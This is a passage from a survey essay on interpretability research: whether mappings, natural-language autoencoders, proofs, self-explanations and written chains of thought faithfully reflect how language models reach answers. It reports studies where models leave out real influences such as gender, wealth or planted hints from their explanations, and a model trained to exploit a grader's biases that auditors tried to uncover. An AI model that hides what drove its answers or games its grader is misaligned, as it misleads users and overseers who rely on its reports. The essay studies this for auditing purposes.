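The first researcher replaces the neurons for A and B. Her theory predicts a subtotal of 6 and an output of 6 + 4 = 10, and the network outputs 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. The second replaces the neurons for B and C. His theory predicts 2 + 9 = 11, and the network outputs 2 + 1 + 8 = 11. Both theories will pass this test for every possible pair of runs, although they differ on which numbers the network adds first. The network computes neither subtotal. Swapping neurons one at a time would show that it keeps the numbers separate, but neither theory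 rules that out, because each predicts only what happens when the pair changes together.

#### Matching any network to any algorithm

In this example, a pair of neurons stands for a subtotal. Researchers can also use more complicated mappings between activations and the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if researchers allow any mapping.

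The reason is much the same as with an overly powerful probe. If each input produces a different activation vector, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the vector, compute the algorithm's intermediate step itself, and after the swap produce a new vector that makes the network give the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models that had random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping they passed 100 per cent of the causal tests for an algorithm that can.

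Most researchers allow only linear mappings. This restriction rules out the worst cases and makes sense if models store features as directions, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow when a slightly more complicated mapping fits better. Linear mappings can still mislead, since Makelov's example needs only a single direction.

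Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict what a model will do and help people control it. Both theories about the adding network meet that standard, since each correctly predicts the results of its own interventions. This fits Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which is relative to a stated set of interventions. I find this persuasive for someone who wants to correct a model's errors, but less so for an auditor who wants to know whether the model computed a particular intermediate step, such as the subtotal of A and B, because two theories can pass the same tests and give opposite answers.

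#### Different models, different mechanisms

Several networks can also do a task equally well in different ways. This differs from one network having several explanations, because each network might have a single correct explanation. The mistake would then be to apply one network's explanation to another.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers trained from different random starting points, with a separate sparse autoencoder for each. In the later layers, at least 98 per cent of the features in one network had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.89. By the usual standard, the networks had learned the same features. Yet predictions about what individual components do didn't carry over well from one network to another, with correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The paper attributes this to the networks' internal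 spaces being rotated relative to each other. An explanation tested on a model therefore needs testing again after the model is retrained, even if the features look the same.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

Natural-language autoencoders, the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, replace the dictionary of features with English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the vector came from, and rebuilds the vector from the text. Training improves the match between the two vectors, which the researchers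 measure as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors) / (error from always guessing the average vector)

This objective doesn't require readable English, and the verbaliser produced nonsense when the researchers started training from unmodified copies. So they first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of a text. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style.

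#### What the descriptions have helped to find

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation with the edited vector didn't change the rhyme, although it did in Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. So the description included something that affects the rhyme, but it didn't capture the whole plan.

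A better case concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the model switched languages, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed their suspicion without relying on the autoencoder being right.

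They also tried the method on a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of the system that graded its answers. AI agents with access to the descriptions could find this underlying cause of its behavior without seeing the training data, while agents given sparse autoencoders did not reliably benefit from them. But the result depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

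#### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Many claims in the descriptions are false. In a text about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the rebuilt vector became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens, treating them as hypotheses, and checking them by other means.

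Šekrst and Geld's objection, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, also applies to the Dallas question. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests why a model asked about Dallas would answer "Austin". If the reconstructor recovered only the reference to Texas, both descriptions would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment as showing that the score depends on how closely claims relate to the text, not on whether they are true, because false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. They also note that the experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

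An Alignment Forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, directly tests how well a model's activations can be reconstructed from false explanations. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released. They started one from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After the same reinforcement learning, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. Yet when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims against the original texts, it rated 99.3 per cent of the second autoencoder's claims as implausible.

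The ordinary autoencoder also did badly. During reinforcement learning, its reconstructions improved, but the share of its claims that Claude judged plausible fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more accurate. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that training made their own descriptions somewhat more informative, and that these were false about as often as before.

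A likely explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small part of the description. Even when Claude was told to lie, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, trained using only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that last word, explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false statements may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could learn to decode. For example, if Claude regularly turned texts about dogs into claims about boats, the reconstructor could learn that "boat" means "dog".

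Some evidence supports the method. When the experimenters had Claude express a love of Carthage in its summaries, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of it, so the training does remove material that doesn't help to identify the activation. The experimenters also used a small model and little data. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64 per cent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24 per cent of those about details. But that autoencoder explained less of the variance, 61 per cent, so the comparison again gives no reason to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

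I think the objection is right about the score but not about every use of the method. Another experiment used the model's behaviour as evidence. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but say this doesn't establish whether it is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers.

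One proposal is to test descriptions of activations routinely. A researcher would edit the part of a description that says what an activation does, then check whether the vector rebuilt from the description changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that part. If it does, the researcher would steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors and see whether it behaves as the description implies. This would take much less work than building an attribution graph for every prompt. It would help least with hidden goals or an unspoken suspicion of being tested, because rival descriptions of those states can predict the same behaviour. Those states are among the main things auditors want the tool to find.

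The autoencoders take a lot of computation to train and use. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description of a single activation is about 500 tokens long. Auditors can therefore use them on only selected parts of a long conversation, and may miss the part that matters.

### Proving what a small model does

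All of these tests use a sample of inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for very small transformers that output the largest number in a short list. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 models trained from different random starting points. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model.

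The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works. It is also infeasible for language models. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible prompts of six tokens, the length of "Can you stop the dog from".

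A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. In these models, the attention head gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. If someone can prove that the weight is always large enough, and that copying favours the right answer by a wide enough margin, they don't need to check each list separately. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that among proofs of a given kind, a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee. A proof is therefore an unusually strict test of an explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

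The parts of a model that an explanation leaves out make it hard to prove that the model's answers are correct. Real weights contain many small irregularities that belong to no identified mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and ten such irregularities can each add or subtract up to 0.5. In practice they mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 1 or less. But a proof that doesn't account for how they are related must allow for all ten reducing the lead at once, by a total of 5, so it can't guarantee the right answer even when the model gives it. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a central obstacle, and a larger model has many more places for it to happen.

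A proof also requires an exact statement of what the model should do. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, that statement takes one line. Nobody can write a comparable definition of the right continuation for an arbitrary English sentence, so even unlimited computing power would not extend these guarantees to most of what language models do.

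## Explanations a model gives of its own answers

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph, published in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, has two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined these results to answer 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

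Schools teach addition that way, but the graph doesn't show the model using that method. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features. They also tested the last-digit feature in a journal citation where the model has to work out the year 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature's label is correct.

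Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding separately, through training on the answers. The question was also ambiguous. People who ask "how did you get that?" often want to know why the answer is right, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to prove that 36 + 59 = 95, even though the model didn't add the numbers that way.

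Psychologists have found something similar in people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases report a reason that would make sense, without having observed what caused their choice.

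The shoppers and Claude both left out what made the difference and gave a reason that any bystander could have given. The comparison is otherwise only suggestive, because the shoppers overlooked an influence on their choice, whereas Claude misdescribed a procedure. The addition case is also a single exchange with one model, and a similar mistake in people is not evidence of how a transformer comes to make it.

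### Why these accounts are hard to check

A highlighting score implies that removing the word would cause a definite change in the output. The explanation "Candidate B has excellent problem-solving skills" is less definite, because it leaves open how much the skills mattered and whether B would have lost without them. If the explanation doesn't mention age, a reader can't tell whether age had no effect on the answer or the explanation left it out. Researchers have to decide what an explanation implies before they can test it, and they usually use another language model to do this.

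Training also makes a model's explanations harder to verify, because it rewards the model for giving the reason a person would have given, whether or not that reason affected the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility (2024)* adds that checking these explanations against gradients or heat maps is nearly impossible because current models are so large and companies often keep the weights private. Most tests therefore use only the model's inputs and outputs.

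### Asking the model again

An early solution was to ask for explanations that are easier to test. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to edit a text so that their answer would change, to list the words they couldn't answer without, or to black out those words themselves. The researchers then gave the model the altered text in a new chat, so that the earlier request was no longer in its context.

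In one illustration, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. Asked for a small edit that would make it accept the applicant, the model changes the degree to computer science. Given the edited version in a new chat, it accepts the applicant, so the edit passes the test.

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks, with inconsistent results. With the largest Llama 2, edits worked only for film reviews, and word lists worked only for two of the other three tasks. On film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out text for the larger Falcon. The researchers concluded that people shouldn't generally trust self-explanations. These models are now old, but newer models don't remove a problem that the researchers recognised in the method. A model that imitates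 people well enough at both judging and explaining will pass without any access to its own workings. Anybody could have guessed, for example, that a computer science degree would help someone apply for a programming job.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all the faithfulness tests they reviewed measure only self-consistency. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs agree with one another, but none compares the explanation with the internal process that produced the answer. A model could compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, perhaps with different weights, and still produce consistent outputs. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

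They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the first time the tests had been compared this way. In one test, a few words are inserted into the input, and the explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention those words. Other tests alter a chain of thought. On e-SNLI, the share of cases that Llama 2-7B passed ranged from 1 to 65 per cent depending on the test. GPT-2 got 100 per cent on two tests and 0 on three others because it hardly reacts to changes in its input. Such a model always passes a test that requires the answer to stay the same and fails one that requires it to change. It's therefore doubtful that these tests all measure faithfulness.

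#### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank offer their own measure, CC-SHAP, which doesn't require altered inputs designed for the purpose. It asks whether the words that mattered for the answer also mattered for writing the explanation. The first step is to compute each input token's Shapley value φ(j) for the answer and turn the values into shares:

r(j) = φ(j) / Σ |φ(i)|, summed over all input tokens i

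A share is negative if the token made the answer less likely. The second step repeats the calculation for every token of the explanation and averages the results, giving each input token one share in the whole explanation. The last step takes the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares, which is negative when the lists point in broadly opposite directions.

Suppose that "stop", "dog" and "from" have shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the answer "barking", and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the explanation "because dogs often bark". Then

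CC-SHAP = (0.03 + 0.40 + 0.02) / (0.616 × 0.812) ≈ 0.90

On e-SNLI, the average score for explanations given after the answer ranged from −0.11 for Llama 2-7B to 0.18 for the chat version of Mistral-7B. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training, but Falcon showed no such pattern. Size made no clear difference across models with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

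CC-SHAP has a serious weakness of its own because it ignores what the explanation says. If a model relied heavily on the word "dog" for its answer, it would presumably also do so when writing "the dog had nothing to do with it", so this false explanation could score as well as a true one. Because the measure uses Shapley values, it also averages over contexts that differ from the actual one. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their own objection applies to CC-SHAP, which they say also measures self-consistency, only somewhat closer to the model's internal workings.

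A good reply to the objection is that it sets a standard nobody has specified. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Under the definition Steerling-8B's developers use, an explanation is faithful about changes in the input if it correctly implies how the answer responds to them. That is enough for a rejected applicant who wants to know whether gender counted, but it can't show whether a model added by carrying or by the two parallel paths, because both give the same sum.

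### Which facts mattered, and which the model mentioned

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents the most informative test of this kind. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked about two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, each with some good qualities. The model preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

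Their method does this systematically. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version. A concept's causal effect is the average, over the changed versions x′ of a question x, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

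D = Σ P(y | x′) · log [ P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ], summed over the possible answers y

This is zero if the change makes no difference. With natural logarithms, the percentages in the nursing example give 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, the researchers also fit a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have similarly sized effects across the dataset.

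GPT-4o then measures how often the explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. In the nursing example, the rate for gender is 0 per cent. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' causal effects and these rates, so it is high when the explanations mostly mention the concepts that influenced the answer.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a version of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, that other researchers had modified to elicit rationalisations from models. They also used 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The table gives the average scores, with 90 per cent intervals.

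| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model came first on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the order may be due to chance. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One checks the oven, the other asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined, and the GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered a trained reluctance to stereotype, which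 the GPT models left out of their explanations.

On the same question, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, but its explanations almost never implied that wealth mattered. It still scored 0.72 because its explanations did mention the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. A correlation can be high even when the explanations completely omit the factor a user would care about.

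A medical question concerns the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Her mental state on arrival had a larger effect on Claude's answer than any other concept (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would have misunderstood what the recommendation depended on.

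The samples are small, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting questions. The method changes one concept at a time and can fail when concepts are correlated, for example if the model can infer a missing detail from another. Matton and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, so the explanations probably came before the answers. Parcalabescu and Frank count this test, too, as a test of self-consistency, but it compares what a model wrote with effects that the researchers measured separately. A finding like the one about the nurses is useful under either classification.

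### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

An explanation has simulatability if it helps a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, a reader has more reason to expect a different answer for a much younger patient than if the model had cited chest pain.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took records from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the strange texts that artificial edits can produce. Five other language models then had to predict the answer to the second question, once knowing only the answer to the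 first and once with the explanation as well. Since the predictors knew the first answer either way, an explanation got no credit for repeating it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains from 11 to 36.5 per cent. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Some of the shortfall from 100 per cent is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of only 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations produced a gain of 36 per cent.

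The gains varied by topic, at 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. In 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

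That looks like the hidden bias Matton and colleagues found, but it wasn't typical. When models predicted income, their explanations misled more often if the paired records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, and are not concealing prejudice. However, their income data weren't designed to provoke rationalisation, unlike the version of BBQ that Matton and colleagues used.

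A model's explanations may help people predict its answers much less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and asked them to predict its answers to variations of those questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, assumed that the model would therefore call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

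Language models acting as judges gained far more in the same study, about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. But the judge agreed with people on only about 60 per cent of the questions that both answered. The good results from Mayne and colleagues therefore show that the explanations contain usable information, but not that people can use it. Hong and Roth also warn that an explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's decision process.

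### Do models know something about themselves that outsiders don't?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor as much as the model's own. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, with a gain that was larger by between 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). In every family except Gemma 3, this advantage might come from private reasoning that the other model had no access to. The Gemma models don't reason before answering, so their advantage must have another cause.

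This is the best available answer to the objection that anyone could have guessed the explanation, but the advantage of a model's own explanations is small. For GPT-5, the gain was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's, which is 88 per cent as large. In the other model families, the proportion was between 91 and 95 per cent.

The advantage does not require anything like introspection either. One model may have learned to treat chest pain as a more important sign of heart disease than another model does. It will then tend to rely on chest pain in its diagnoses and mention it in its explanations, because the same learned association affects both. Its explanation would contain something true about its behaviour even if the model had not inspected how it reached the diagnosis. A model whose explanations are quite reliable in this way could still give a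 wrong description of how it does arithmetic.

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses from examples of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short response, but not on more complex ones.

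Mayne and colleagues reported in 2025 that when models rewrote an input to change their own answer, they usually succeeded but edited far more than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible edit, they tended to edit too little to change the answer. A model that could accurately predict which edits would change its answer would not make both mistakes.

### Training models to describe themselves

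Training may make a model's explanations more useful for prediction. Mayne and colleagues tested the open model Olmo 3 at several stages and found signs of this improvement during the training that follows the initial learning from text, although nobody had trained the model for that purpose.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues directly tested whether models can report how they make choices. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things like flats and loans according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models had never seen the weights written down, yet they could report them with some accuracy. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including about choices that this training didn't cover. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have found them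 by imitating what people usually say about flats.

Plunkett and colleagues had correct descriptions to train on only because they had planted the weights themselves. A model trained this way might learn to report how it weighs light against quiet but still describe the addition method taught in schools instead of the one it uses. Mayne and colleagues also question whether good results in harmless settings carry over to cases where a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Their datasets gave the models no clear incentive to do so.

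## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A chain of thought comes before the answer and so can influence it, but many researchers also treat the text as a record of how the model works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and estimated that 21.7 per cent made central claims that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect how the model reached its answer. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made such claims.

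### Three claims about written reasoning

People who call a chain of thought faithful may mean that it influences the answer, mentions every important influence on the answer, or helps a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose several models answer A to a multiple-choice question, but answer C when the question includes a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.

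One model writes a chemical argument for C and doesn't mention the professor. If someone deletes the argument but leaves the note, the model goes back to A, so the argument influences the answer. But a reader who trusts the argument will wrongly expect the model to answer C without the note.

Another model answers C regardless of what it writes in its reasoning. The reasoning lists the professor's opinion among a dozen considerations without indicating which of them mattered. It mentions every important influence, but it has no effect on the answer, and a reader can't use it to predict what the model would do without the note.

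A third model also answers C regardless of the reasoning it writes, and it never mentions the professor. However, it writes "clearly C" only when it follows a note of this kind. A reader who has noticed this pattern can predict that the answer will change without the note, even though the phrase doesn't affect the answer or mention its cause.

Barez and colleagues set a higher standard than any of these claims. They require that each step affects the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on the steps, that the text discloses all the critical causes, and that the reasoning is sound. The last condition is doubtful because a faithful account of mistaken reasoning has to include the mistake. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not strictly required, but they also list it among the jointly necessary conditions.

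### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests that alter a model's written reasoning and record how this affects the answer. An example from Barez and colleagues can illustrate these tests. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30.

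A researcher can cut the reasoning short after "169" and make the model answer at once. If it still answers 30, it didn't need the rest of the text. It could have got from 169 to 30 within its activations, or from a memory of this very common triangle.

The researcher can also insert an error, such as changing 169 to 196, and let the model continue. A model that follows its own text will take the square root of 196, get 14 and answer 31. An answer of 30 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have read it and silently corrected the mistake. Barez and colleagues describe a model that computes the third side as 16 and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment.

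The filler test replaces the whole chain of thought with dots. If the answer stays the same, the model can reach it without the words, but it may still have used them when they were there. Similarly, if two sentences in a text give the date of a bridge, deleting one without changing the answer doesn't show which sentence the model used originally. The paraphrasing test rewords the chain while keeping its meaning the same for a reader. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the exact wording that the reader would not have noticed.

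Lanham and colleagues found that the written reasoning influenced the model's answer much more on some tasks than on others, so a result for school mathematics may not hold for medical questions.

#### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including several commercial ones, by removing single sentences from their written reasoning. They call a step necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, 0.1 per cent of its steps were necessary and 98.2 per cent were sufficient. For o4-mini, the figures were 88.3 and 1.6 per cent.

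Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative, but the test can't establish that. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences explaining why this was a criticism. Any one of them could be removed without changing the answer, even if the model used them all.

A result for Kimi-K2.5 is doubtful evidence that reasoning can matter a great deal when no single step does. On school mathematics problems, the model got 96 per cent right with written reasoning and 2 per cent without it, but only 1.4 per cent of its steps were necessary. Without reasoning, Kimi also scored only 3 per cent on the film reviews, where random guessing would score about 50, so it was probably not giving its answers in a form that the scoring recognised. The same problem may also explain the 2 per cent in mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats, but this didn't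 settle the question because Kimi scored zero on all of them.

#### Whether steps depend on the steps that support them

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the argument on the page with the model's actual dependence on it. In the triangle problem, the final sum needs the length of the third side but not the opening remark that a perimeter is the sum of all sides. Liu and colleagues estimate how much information each step, and the answer, takes from the earlier text. They call the part that comes from supporting steps D2 and the part that comes from other earlier steps D1:

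unfaithful share = D1 / (D1 + D2)

If this share is high, the model relies on text that its own argument gives no reason to rely on. In mathematical and multi-step problems, answers with a higher share were consistently more uncertain, but not consistently less accurate. The measure treats everything in the question as given, so it would miss the influence of the professor's note.

#### Removing a step's content from the weights

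Deleting a sentence about Pythagoras's theorem from a model's written reasoning doesn't remove the theorem from the model's weights, so Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the weights instead. For each reasoning step, they train the model to make that step unlikely, with a constraint that keeps its other behaviour roughly the same. They then ask for the answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful.

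A changed answer is evidence that the model relies on the knowledge stated in the step, which tests that edit only the text can't provide. But it doesn't show that the written sentence had any effect, since the model answers without it. The method also works only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Tutek and colleagues count a whole chain as faithful if any step passes, so a chain with one relevant sentence and many irrelevant ones can still count as faithful.

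### Is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

Reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on an answer cannot explain that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) summarises two relevant studies from the same year. Boppana and colleagues probed models' activations and found that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing. Ye and colleagues found that the text has less and less influence on the answer after 70 to 85 per cent of the chain of reasoning.

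These findings are compatible, but they support different conclusions. By Ye and colleagues' measure, most of the chain comes before the point where influence declines. A probe that predicts the final answer halfway through the chain shows only that the activations contain a likely answer at that stage. Later steps might still have changed it, just as a person checking a sum usually confirms the first result but sometimes doesn't.

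Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened on the activations of five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once directly and once after its own written reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that were active at the answer in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

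Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, so the direct answer depended on features that were also active after the reasoning. But the degree of overlap predicted this dependence poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also found that some features with a strong effect corresponded to nothing in the written text.

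Wang and colleagues kept only questions that got the same answer with and without written reasoning. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer, the cases where it is most likely to explain the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought includes what influenced the answer by adding an influence themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in their written reasoning, which instead justified whichever option they had picked.

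Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer to a given question. Five were sentences or tags in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen this option before. The sixth only reordered the options. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with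 the five text hints.

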